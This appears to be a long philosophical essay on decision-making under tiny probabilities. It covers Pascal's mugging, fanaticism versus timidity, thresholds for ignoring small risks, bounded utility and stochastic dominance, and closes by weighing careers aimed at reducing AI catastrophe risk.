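- *Timidity* means that a slight fall in probability sometimes can't be made up for by any increase in the prize. This has to be true however strictly we define "slight".
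- *Non-transitivity* means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Suppose you aren't timid. The devil can then make up for each slight fall in probability with a large enough prize, so he can build a chain of tickets from certainty down to 10^-18, each better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, and since he could do the same for any prize and any probability, you are reckless. So if you think no prize at 10^-18 could be worth a guaranteed year of life, you must either accept that at some point in the chain no prize is large enough to make up for a slight fall in probability, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

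You can refuse the devil's actual terms without being timid, because you might want more than a tenfold increase. Suppose the value of a life is the number of digits in its length in years, so that one year is worth 1, ten years 2 and a hundred years 3. You should then stop after about 1,000 trades. But if the devil doubles the number of digits with each trade, he can still lead you to a probability of 10^-18.

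Some people will find timidity easy to accept here, because they doubt that a life of 10^1,000 years is much better than one of 10^999 years. In a *Summary* of the paper, Tomi Francis replaces the years with other people's lives. Each ticket now saves ten times as many people as the one before, with a chance only 0.1% lower. It is much harder to say that the extra people don't matter.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity, which has its own large literature. A standard objection is that it makes people exploitable. If you prefer each ticket to the one before but also prefer the first to the last, the devil can let you swap up to the last ticket, charge you a small fee to swap back to the first, and then start again.

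### What timidity costs

Timid people have to turn down offers that seem obviously good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and would then save 1,000 people. Suppose a timid person thinks this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large.

Someone now offers to upgrade the machine so that it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This is clearly better. The next upgrade changes the numbers to 100,000 and 998. Each upgrade almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person thinks this is no better than the original machine, so they must reject at least one of the upgrades or give up transitivity.

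Timidity can also make our decisions depend on events that we can't affect. Suppose that a stranger in a distant galaxy has a 9.9% chance of saving 1,000 people there. We have two options:

- The first saves a billion people here if the stranger succeeds, and nobody otherwise.
- The second has a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 people here, which happens only in cases where the stranger fails.

Across both galaxies, one option gives a 9.9% chance of saving a billion and 1,000 people, and the other gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000. The timid person has already said that the first option is no better than the second, so they must hold that a 9.9% chance of saving a billion people here is no better than a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000. If the stranger had never tried to save anyone, the timid person could have agreed that the chance of saving the billion was better.

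### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that these consequences are worse than fanaticism. He first questions the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, their sense that a 10^-18 chance doesn't matter isn't good evidence that it doesn't.

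A common defence of maximising expected value is that it works out best in the long run. Critics reply that nobody lives long enough to benefit from a bet that almost never succeeds. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so even these bets will succeed eventually. This isn't much help at a probability of 10^-18, because if all 8.2 billion people alive took one such bet every day, they would wait more than 300,000 years on average for a single win. Wilkinson also suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but then the argument depends on people we will never meet.

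His next argument is a dilemma. Suppose someone thinks that a 10^-18 chance of saving lives is never better than saving one person for certain, however many lives it might save. Could a 10^-18 chance of saving enough lives be better than curing one person's headache for certain?

If a large enough prize would make this person choose the gamble over curing one headache for sure, their judgments depend on the scale of the stakes. Wilkinson assumes that the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing in it, so curing some number of headaches is as good as saving a life. Suppose we multiply the benefits of both options by that number. The sure option is then as good as saving a life, and the person rejects the gamble, even though the probabilities and the ratio of the benefits haven't changed.

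If no number of lives would be enough, the person's judgments are extremely sensitive to tiny changes in probability. Between 10^-18 and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where the lower chance of saving any number of lives is no better than the higher chance of curing a headache.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's best-known argument is adapted from an old objection to the view that we should maximise average happiness. On that view, whether having a child makes the world better depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count towards the average. This seems absurd, since nothing we do now can affect them.

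Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem, because their choices can depend on how unsure they are about the distant past, such as life in ancient Egypt. Suppose someone prefers saving one person for certain to a 10^-18 chance of saving a vast number, but is very unsure how much happiness and suffering there was in the past. Saving one more person then hardly changes the chance that the total value of history reaches any particular level. The gamble changes that chance by more, because it might add an enormous amount. With the right kind of uncertainty, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure option to reach every level and more likely to reach some, so it must be better overall.

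The argument works only if the uncertainty is very large. For a sure gain of one life and a probability of 10^-18, Wilkinson's method uses a distribution with a spread of at least 10^18 lives. Nobody is that uncertain about ancient Egypt, so at this probability the argument has to rely on uncertainty about distant galaxies instead.

Wilkinson then moves the example to the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less about. Suppose years of research could settle exactly how well its people lived. Whatever the answer, it would add the same known amount to both options, and the person would go back to preferring the certain rescue. They know this in advance, yet until they do the research, they have to prefer the gamble. He considers this deeply irrational, and worse than accepting fanaticism.

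### The St Petersburg game

Fanatics have serious problems of their own. The oldest comes from the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the game saves two lives. If it happens on the second, it saves four, on the third eight, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Somebody who maximises the expected number of lives saved should therefore give up a certain chance to save a trillion people in order to play, although half the time the game saves only two.

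Nearly all of this value comes from extremely unlikely results. The first 60 tosses contribute only 60 lives to the expected value. The rest comes from games that last longer than 60 tosses, and the chance of such a game is less than 10^-18.

The game always saves a finite number of people, but a follower of expected value thinks playing it is better than saving any finite number for certain. So whatever the result, even a billion people saved, they would rather give up those lives and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is reckless, not just a follower of expected value, will feel the same way about some version of the game with large enough prizes.

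Francis describes another problem, called infinity obsession. Like Pascal, a reckless person should prefer any chance of infinitely many happy years to a guarantee of any finite number. They would therefore ignore every ordinary good and pursue whatever was most likely to lead to an infinite one.

### Objections from Russell and Goodsell

Russell uses games like this to argue that fanatics are also committed to the strange consequences that Wilkinson, Beckstead and Thomas object to. He builds on a result that Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics.

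Suppose that a coin toss determines whether people in a distant galaxy play the St Petersburg game. They play if it lands heads, and otherwise save nobody. We can choose to play our own game on heads or on tails. If we play on heads, both galaxies get the same result from the same series of tosses. Considered alone, our two options are equally good, since each has a 50% chance of letting us play. But the total number of people saved in both galaxies has different probabilities:

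| Total lives saved | Chance if we play on heads | Chance if we play on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Playing on tails is clearly better, because it replaces a 50% chance of saving nobody with a 50% chance of saving two people. So even a fanatic's choice should depend on what is happening in the distant galaxy. If all that matters is the total number of happy lives, anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny that better odds of better results make an option better.

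Russell's answer to the Indus Valley argument is similar. He considers two independent St Petersburg games, where the second always saves one more person than the first would for the same number of tosses. The second game is better. But if a fanatic learned how the second game ends before choosing, they would rather play the first, because the number of people saved by the second would be finite whatever the outcome. The fanatic therefore prefers the second game now, while knowing that learning its outcome would make them prefer the first. This is the same kind of inconsistency that Wilkinson called irrational.

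These objections don't show that fanaticism is false. Russell finds that the principles behind Wilkinson's arguments rule out fanaticism when we apply them to infinite games, while weaker versions of the same principles still support it. One of his examples shows how hard it is to escape. Suppose that each extra happy life counts for half as much as the one before, so that the value of n happy lives is

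U(n) = −2^(−n)

This value can never rise above zero, which avoids fanaticism about good outcomes because no number of happy lives is worth a large enough sacrifice at a small enough probability. A known number of past lives doesn't affect our choices, because it multiplies all the values by the same amount. But the formula leads to extreme fanaticism about bad outcomes. It has to cover miserable lives, which count as negative values of n, so 60 of them have a value of −2^60, or about −10^18. Someone who followed the formula would create one miserable life for certain to avoid a 10^-18 chance of creating 60.

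Russell concludes that every consistent view is very strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

### Wilkinson's reply

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts part of the criticism. The argument from the distant stranger assumes that events we can't affect should never change how we rank our options. Russell and Goodsell showed that this assumption is too strong, so the argument fails.

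Wilkinson replaces the principle that distant events shouldn't matter with a weaker one, that they shouldn't matter when they are *statistically independent* of the results of our choices. In Russell's example, one coin decides what happens in both galaxies, so the weaker principle doesn't apply. But what happened in ancient Egypt is statistically independent of a gamble we take today, so the argument about uncertainty over the past still leads to fanaticism.

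Russell could ask why anyone should accept the weaker principle except to save the argument. Wilkinson answers that when past events are independent of our choice, learning about them never changes the choice itself. Whether the Egyptians were happy or miserable affects only the amount added equally to both options, and it seems reasonable to ignore that. Learning about one of the infinite games does change the choice, because it replaces a gamble with a fixed number.

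This is a good reply, but Wilkinson notes that the new principle leads to almost every conclusion of expected value theory, not just fanaticism. For example, it implies that a 51% chance of saving two million people is better than saving one million for certain. Many careful people would choose the certain million, and anyone who thinks that is reasonable has grounds for rejecting the principle. The argument therefore shows that people who accept some caution about risk must let facts about the distant past affect their choices, but not that they are wrong to be cautious.

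### Could both choices be rational?

Even if fanaticism is false, rationality might still permit fanatical bets. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) distinguishes three positions on these bets. Fanatics say rationality requires us to take them when the prize is large enough. Anti-fanatics say it sometimes requires us to refuse them, whatever the prize. Permissivists say it requires neither.

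Tarsney argues that anti-fanaticism is hard to apply consistently to real decisions. In most such decisions, the important outcomes already have substantial probabilities, and our choice changes those probabilities slightly. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote raises by a minute amount. A donor might likewise slightly reduce a substantial risk of extinction. Anti-fanatics who don't want to sacrifice sure benefits for such tiny effects should therefore object to tiny *changes* in probability as well as to tiny probabilities.

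But this can lead someone to accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. Suppose they always prefer a certain small benefit to changing the chance of a much better outcome by 10^-18. The world could go in 10^18 equally likely ways, and they start with the same large number of benefits in each case. They would accept a trade that adds one benefit in every case but removes 10^18 + 1 benefits from a single case, because the loss has only a 10^-18 chance of affecting them. If they make this trade once for each case, every case gains 10^18 benefits and loses 10^18 + 1, so they are certain to end up one benefit worse off.

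Nobody could complete this sequence in practice, since at one trade a second it would take over 30 billion years. Tarsney accepts that long cycles are less troubling than short ones, but he still thinks circular preferences are a serious problem. To avoid them, an anti-fanatic would have to deny that every outcome could be at least slightly better or worse, or that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one.

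He therefore advises people who dislike fanaticism to become permissivists. A permissivist can have no settled preference between a certain rescue and a 10^-18 chance of something vastly better, without regarding them as equally good. They can choose either, but must then treat that choice as a commitment. In the sequence above, they could accept trade after trade and then refuse the last one, because it would leave them with something certainly worse than what they started with.

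Tarsney doesn't try to answer the arguments for fanaticism, and permissivism gives little guidance on what to do. Its main advantage is that it avoids the contradiction without requiring anyone to stake everything on a tiny chance. He also mentions work by Goodsell showing how to build a consistent theory with no upper limit on value, so fanatics can avoid contradiction too.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more sceptical of formal decision theory, which he regards as an optional tool that is useful in many ordinary cases but fails when the values are extreme. On this view, a paradox about 10^41,400 years of life is a reason to stop using the tool in such cases, and it isn't irrational to refuse the devil's last ticket without a theory that explains the refusal.

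This is a reasonable response to the devil's offer, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Someone who approves of every trade but refuses the final ticket has non-transitive preferences, whether or not they use a formal theory. It is also unclear at what point expected value stops being reliable. If it fails at 10^52 future lives, it might also fail at 10^14, and people who set budgets for preventing disasters would still need some way to decide.

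### What each view implies at 10^-18

Suppose that someone can either save one person for certain or take a 10^-18 chance of saving a much larger number.

| View | Which option should they choose? |
|---|---|
| Expected value | The gamble, if it could save more than 10^18 people |
| Fanaticism without expected value | The gamble, if the number is large enough, which could mean far more than 10^18 |
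| Timidity | Possibly the certain rescue, however large the number, if no prize can make up for a probability this low |
| Non-transitivity | Possibly the certain rescue, even if they would accept every small trade that leads from it to the gamble |
| Permissivism | Either, as long as their choices fit together |
| Schwitzgebel's view | Whichever seems better on reflection, since the formula may not apply |

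If only the 8.2 billion people alive today are at stake, expected value also favours the certain rescue. The dispute therefore matters only for people who count future generations and expect a great many of them.

For those people, the arguments don't show that a rational person must follow expected value. Wilkinson's argument comes closest, but his principle will persuade only those willing to give up almost all caution about risk. The arguments also don't show that following expected value is irrational, since the alternatives have comparable problems.

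Even someone who accepts fanaticism doesn't have to spend $4 billion on removing a 10^-18 risk. Fanaticism implies only that *some* future would be valuable enough to justify the cost. Without expected value or a similar rule to determine how valuable it must be, that future could be larger than any the universe can hold.

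## Is it rational to ignore probabilities below some threshold?

A 10^-18 risk would stop being a puzzle if we could treat it as zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the natural temptation when a probability is around 10^-20, however serious the consequences. Philosophers use the term *small-probability discounting* for the rule that we should set every probability below some threshold to zero and then calculate expected value as usual. The idea is over 300 years old but much harder to apply than it sounds.

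### From Bernoulli to Monton

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, suggested that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). Ignoring such cases makes the game's expected value finite. If we ignore every result with a probability below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count, and the version that saves lives has an expected value of 13 lives.

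Later writers tried to set a specific threshold. The French naturalist Buffon and his younger contemporary Condorcet based theirs on the risk of dying within a day. In a popular book of 1943, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed different thresholds for different scales, from one person's daily life up to the whole universe. He wanted to identify which events we can treat as impossible and wasn't weighing them against enormous stakes.

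Two philosophers have recently revived the idea of ignoring very small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits this but doesn't require it, and he didn't specify a threshold. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton goes further and argues that we should ignore very small probabilities whatever is at stake, because people who don't will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close to death. He suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks each person can choose their own, within reason.

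| Author | Threshold | Reason | Is 10^-18 below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies today, which sensible people ignore | Yes, 100 trillion times smaller |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die today than a man of 37, which keeps nobody awake | Yes, 7 trillion times smaller |
| Borel, one person | 1 in a million | Roughly a Parisian's chance of dying in traffic on a given day | Yes, a trillion times smaller |
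| Borel, the Earth | 10^-15 | Allows for billions of people | Yes, 1,000 times smaller |
| Borel, the universe | 10^-50 | Allows for everything that happens anywhere | No |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal judgement | Yes, 500 times smaller |

Almost everyone who has named a threshold would therefore let us ignore a 10^-18 risk. But their reasons are weak. Buffon's figure is for a single day, and a man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is too high to ignore. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also points out that it matters how much we must sacrifice to avoid a risk. People wear seatbelts to avoid very small risks, but they wouldn't necessarily make large sacrifices at the same odds.

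### Splitting one risk into many

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe ends humanity within the next hundred years. That is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, so he would take it seriously. But a century has about 36,500 days, so the chance that the catastrophe happens on any particular day is about 1 in 3.7 million, which Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. If they ignore it for every day, they ignore the whole 1%. If we divide the century into ten-thousandths of a second instead, the chance for each interval falls below Monton's threshold too.

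In a more extreme case from Beckstead and Thomas, someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so anyone who ignores improbable outcomes has nothing left to consider. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that any rule for ignoring improbable possibilities depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

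Kosonen considers repairing this by treating equally valuable outcomes as the same. Irrelevant details, such as what the last person was wearing, then no longer distinguish outcomes. But the date of the catastrophe still does, because each day of delay gives billions of people another day of life, so no two dates are equally bad.

Yoaav Isaacs and other critics also object that someone who follows the rule sometimes can't distinguish a better option from a worse one. Suppose two medicines cure a headache equally well, but one has a 10^-18 chance of killing everyone on Earth. Someone who treats that chance as zero has to regard them as equally good.

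Letting the ignored possibilities break ties doesn't solve the problem. If the dangerous medicine costs a penny less, there is no tie, and the rule favours buying it. That saves a penny but creates a risk that the people alive today should pay 8 cents to avoid.

Kosonen notes that the rule can still go wrong in more complicated cases. One example is when a result is split into several less likely ones. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a machine has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer improves it so that, when it works, it saves 1,000 people half the time and 1,001 the other half. Each of these results has a probability of 0.75 in 10,000, so the rule ignores both. It treats the improved machine as worthless and the original as valuable, although the improved machine never does worse.

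### Small risks that add up

Ignoring a tiny probability once may do no harm, but it can be disastrous if many people do it. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. If there are 100,000 defence systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But an operator who follows Buffon would ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance, and so wouldn't fire if firing had even a small downside. If every operator reasons this way, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

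In another of her examples, somebody celebrates by shooting into the air above a crowd of 100,000 people, each of whom has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being hit. The shot has a 50% chance of injuring somebody. But if each person can ignore a risk that small, the shot seems to be good for everyone, because they all enjoy a few seconds of excitement.

This objection is strongest against high thresholds, but it still applies to low ones. Suppose each of the 8.2 billion people alive took one action a day that had a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of ending humanity. The total risk over a century would be about 14%. If each action instead had a 10^-18 chance, the total would be about 1 in 3,300.

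One reply is that we should apply the threshold to what everybody does together. The asteroid operators would then fire, because as a group they are almost certain to succeed. But on this view, an operator with the only defence system should still do nothing, even though his shot is, if anything, more likely to save the world when nobody else is firing. Kosonen points out that what we ought to do would then depend on the choices people face in distant places, even if we can't affect what happens there.

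### Ignoring the extremes instead

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called *tail discounting*. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and set aside the very worst and the very best, up to a fixed probability at each end. We then calculate the expected value of the rest and use the extremes only to break ties.

If we ignore the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each end, a 1% risk of extinction still counts almost in full, however finely we divide it. The improved machine also ranks above the original, because the two tie on the remaining outcomes and the improved machine wins the tie-break.

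But the value of a gamble still changes abruptly at the threshold. A chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives is worth no more than a very slightly higher chance of creating one. Once the probability is just above the threshold, tail discounting is as fanatical as expected value. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is better than any good we could have for certain. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 10^-16 chance of keeping his promise, so under Monton's threshold he would have kept his wallet. If he had put the chance at 10^-15, he would have handed it over even with that threshold. Kosonen doubts that any threshold can rule out all the objectionable gambles and nothing else, though a vague threshold might make the abrupt change less absurd.

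Tail discounting also lets other people take your money. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and you can either save 100 people for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million. You prefer the gamble because it saves about 900 people in expectation, even after you ignore the best 1 in 10,000 of outcomes.

Now suppose you hold a ticket for the gamble, but there is only a 1% chance that the ticket is valid. Your chance of saving a million people is then 1 in 100,000, which you ignore, so you would pay a small fee to exchange your ticket for one that saves 100 people if valid. If you then learn that the new ticket is valid, you prefer the gamble again and pay another fee to switch back, which leaves you with your original ticket after paying two fees. If the new ticket isn't valid, you have paid one fee for nothing.

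Kosonen thinks this may be one of the hardest problems for every kind of small-probability discounting. You could avoid the loss by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but you would later have to choose what you then considered the worse option.

### Tiny changes to large risks

Tail discounting ignores a 10^-18 risk of extinction if that is the whole risk, but it gives full weight to a donation that lowers a 1% risk by 10^-18. The tail contains only the worst outcomes, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, so most of the 1% risk stays in the calculation. Tarsney points out that tail discounting can therefore be just as fanatical as expected value in real decisions like this one.

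We could instead ignore every *situation* with a tiny probability. The situation in which this donation saves humanity has a probability of 10^-18, so we would give the donation no value. But that brings back the problems of splitting and adding up. Tarsney also cites an argument by the philosopher Pietro Cibinel that discounting small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only by producing circular preferences.

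Kosonen, who has studied rules for ignoring small probabilities in more detail than most, concludes that such rules don't refute longtermism. They may still affect which projects longtermists should choose.

### A ceiling on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to limit how much any outcome can count. *Utility* is the number that represents how much an outcome counts in a decision, and it is *bounded* if it has both a ceiling and a floor. The orthodox view in decision theory is that utility is bounded, because the standard axioms of expected utility imply it.

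For example, suppose the utility of n future lives is

u(n) = n ÷ (n + 10 billion)

The first 10 billion lives raise utility from 0 to 1/2. The next 10 billion raise it only to 2/3, and no number of lives can raise it to 1. A 10^-18 chance of saving people is therefore worth less than 10^-18, however many lives the mugger promises to save. If no other lives are at stake, saving one person for certain is worth about 10^-10, which is a hundred million times more.

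The drawback is that an extra life counts for less when many people already exist. Kosonen gives an example with two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The first creates a huge number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates vastly more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. If the value of the smaller number of lives is already close to the ceiling, the extra lives add almost nothing, and the second headache can outweigh them.

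A lower bound on utility has even worse results. If there are already enough miserable lives, the chance of giving one more person a lollipop can make up for an equal chance of creating a great many more miserable lives. Kosonen also proves that someone who combines bounded utility with the total view will sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

Even with bounded utility, a long shot can be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that the past was wonderful too, though they can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. The utopians can choose an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the historians are right, or one that modestly benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the historians are right, utility is already near its upper bound, so further benefits add much less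 than they would if the past had been horrible. The second option may therefore be better, although it will almost certainly help no one.

The same can happen with extinction. Suppose humanity will have another 10^16 lives unless a 10^-18 risk comes true. Under the formula above, adding one life to those 10^16 is worth 10^-22, while removing the risk is worth 10^-18, which is 10,000 times more. Ordinary expected value favors adding the life, because removing the risk saves only 0.01 lives on average. So a rule meant to keep tiny probabilities from dominating our decisions can give this one more weight than expected value does.

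The result changes if the risk of extinction is 1%. There is then a 1% chance that the person we save will be among the last people ever to live, in which case one life is worth about 10^-10. The expected value of saving someone is therefore about 10^-12, far more than that of cutting the risk by 10^-18.

### Better odds at every level

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to explain why we should usually follow expected value but may refuse to when the probability is tiny enough. He starts from a principle that almost nobody rejects.

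One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In an example from Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a 60% chance of saving two people and a 40% chance of saving one dominates a 50% chance of each. Both options are certain to save at least one person, but the first is more likely to save two. Tarsney's principle is that we must never choose a stochastically dominated option.

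On its own, a rule against choosing stochastically dominated options gives us very little guidance. A sure rescue of one person is certain to save at least one person, and a long shot almost certainly isn't, so the long shot can't dominate the rescue however many people it might save. The rescue doesn't dominate the long shot either, because it can't save more than one person, so the rule lets us choose either.

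This can change once we consider how much value the world contains regardless of what we choose. Tarsney calls our uncertainty about that value *background uncertainty*. In an example adapted from Kosonen, we can save one person for certain or take a 40% chance of saving four. A distant planet has a 40% chance of being empty and a 20% chance each of containing one, two or three happy people. For simplicity, suppose our gamble succeeds exactly when the planet is empty.

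| Total number of people | Sure rescue alone | Gamble alone | Sure rescue plus planet | Gamble plus planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| At least 3 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| At least 4 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Neither option dominates when we ignore the planet. When we include it, the gamble is at least as likely as the other option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach most totals. Anyone who cares about the total must then take the gamble, even if they dislike risk.

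Tarsney assumes that the background is independent of whether the gamble succeeds, and shows that with enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value dominates its rival. Dominance is harder to achieve when the higher expected value comes from a smaller probability of a larger prize. A gamble can therefore be required at one probability and optional at a lower one.

### Where the threshold falls

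There is no single threshold, but we can calculate one for a particular kind of uncertainty. Suppose our estimates of the background total are spread evenly around a best guess, and the probability density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every b lives we move away from it (a Laplace distribution). The choice is between a sure gain of s lives and a probability p of gaining V lives. The gamble dominates when V is greater than s and

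p × (1 − e^(−V/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/b)

If the spread b is much larger than the prize V, this condition is approximately pV ≥ s, which is the same as following expected value. If the prize is much larger than the spread, and the sure gain s is small compared with the spread, the condition is approximately p ≥ s/b, so making the prize larger hardly lowers the probability required.

For a sure gain of one life, a long shot with a big enough prize becomes compulsory at a probability of:

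- 10^-2 if the spread is about 100 lives
- 10^-5 if it is about 100,000 lives
- 10^-18 if it is about 10^18 lives

If the sure gain is a million lives, the spread has to be a million times larger in each case.

The shape of the uncertainty matters as much as its size. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, which has thinner tails, no gamble of this kind dominates a sure gain. If someone is 50% sure of the exact background total, a gamble needs at least a 50% chance of success to dominate.

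Like Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt, this one depends on doubts about something remote, since only doubts about distant galaxies could produce a spread of 10^18 lives. Someone with such doubts might be unable to refuse a gamble with a 10^-18 chance of success.

Tarsney's approach also permits too much when there is little background uncertainty. Under it, someone who knew exactly how much value the rest of the world contained could rationally save one person instead of taking a 99.9% chance of saving a million.

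### Being cautious about extinction

Aversion to risk can support either side. In philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of each option. One version squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A 10^-18 chance of saving lives then counts as 10^-36, so the gamble has to save more than 10^36 people to beat saving one for certain. Beckstead and Thomas observe that this still doesn't rule out fanaticism, because a large enough prize would make the gamble the better option.

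The same caution makes a small risk of extinction more important. If extinction is the worst outcome and humanity will otherwise survive, a 10^-18 risk of it counts as about 2 × 10^-18. But someone who thinks a long future full of suffering would be worse than extinction will give the extra weight to that future instead, and may care less about preventing extinction. Caution about whether one's own money does any good also favours bed nets, which are very likely to help somebody.

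### How the approaches compare

The table below shows what each approach recommends when we can either save one person for certain or take a gamble that saves 10^24 people or nobody. The figure of 10^24 is Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of how many lives the future holds. The bounded utility row uses the formula above and assumes that no other lives are at stake.

| Approach | 10^-18 | 10^-5 | 10^-2 |
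|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Buffon's threshold, with or without tail discounting | Sure rescue | Sure rescue | Gamble |
| Condorcet's threshold | Sure rescue | Gamble | Gamble |
| Monton's threshold | Sure rescue | Gamble | Gamble |
| Bounded utility | Sure rescue | Gamble | Gamble |
| Stochastic dominance, spread of 10^10 lives | Either | Gamble | Gamble |
| Stochastic dominance, spread of 10^20 lives | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
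| Caution that squares the probability | Sure rescue | Gamble | Gamble |

Halstead's best guess for the indirect existential risk from climate change is also 10^-5. This falls between the two eighteenth-century thresholds, so Buffon would have ignored the risk but Condorcet would not have.

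## How should work on climate change and work on AI be compared?

In April 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against both a common criticism of people who work on reducing AI risk and a common reply to it. The criticism is that they are victims of Pascal's mugging. The reply is that they can't be, because the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny.

He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the stranger almost certainly can't, but he reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin. When you complain that this is a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

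Handing over your wallet would still be a mistake. The baseline risk is enormous, but the offer is a mugging because your chance of making a difference is minute. Someone who defends a career in AI safety therefore has to show that the career has a reasonable chance of changing the outcome, and a 10% risk of extinction doesn't show that.

### How much can one person change?

Thornley thinks this chance is high enough for AI. The outcome is still open, and he reckons that his readers are at most four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence the decision-makers through other people.

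This is weaker than it sounds, because many people are that well connected. Suppose 100 million of them could together remove a 10% risk. If their effects add up, each person reduces the risk by an average of one in a billion, which would save about eight of the people alive today in expectation. That easily justifies spending an evening writing to a politician, but justifying a career would take a higher chance of making a difference.

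One critic guessed that a person who works on AI safety lowers the risk by 50 in a million at most, and thought this too little to devote a life to. But it is a lot in expected value, equivalent to saving 410,000 of the people alive today. The estimate also looks too high for a typical worker in a large field, since 200 such people would eliminate a 1% risk if their effects added up.

A more serious reply is that AI safety work can backfire. Thornley's stranger either helps or does nothing, but people in AI safety think some respected projects make a catastrophe more likely, and they disagree about which ones. For example, research that makes AI systems more obedient may also make them more profitable and so speed up the development of dangerous ones. If a project has a 3-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2-in-a-million chance of causing one, it lowers the overall risk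 by one in a million. A modest error in either estimate could mean that the project actually raises the risk.

Another reader pointed out that these arguments are often about what a country should do. A government that took a 10% risk seriously could probably reduce it substantially, so in that case a high baseline risk is a fair answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging. Thornley agreed.

### Large efforts and small contributions

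Yudkowsky, who came up with Pascal's mugging, thinks it is a mistake to judge each contribution separately. If a large project either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar or worker can raise its chance of success only by a tiny amount. In his view, the case for contributing becomes a Pascal's wager only when the whole project has a tiny chance of success and someone uses the size of the prize to shut down discussion. He also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes to defend work on existential risk, because he expects some projects to have a moderate chance of helping.

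Voting works the same way. Suppose one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate's policies would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is $30 billion ÷ 10 million, or $3,000, which is a good return on an hour's effort. One of Thornley's readers objected that people have other reasons to vote, since democracy works only if most of them take part. This is true, and makes voting a safer bet than a long-shot career, which may achieve nothing if it doesn't change the outcome.

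Yudkowsky's test is awkward for extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone whatever we do has less reason to donate than someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain. A critic of Yudkowsky suggested that a cause becomes Pascalian when its overall chance of success falls to about 1 in 1,000, and said he would drop his objection if the chance were above 1%. He also calculated that, if we don't count future generations, spending $10 billion to reduce the chance of 10 billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 would cost $10,000 per expected life saved, which is worse than buying bed nets.

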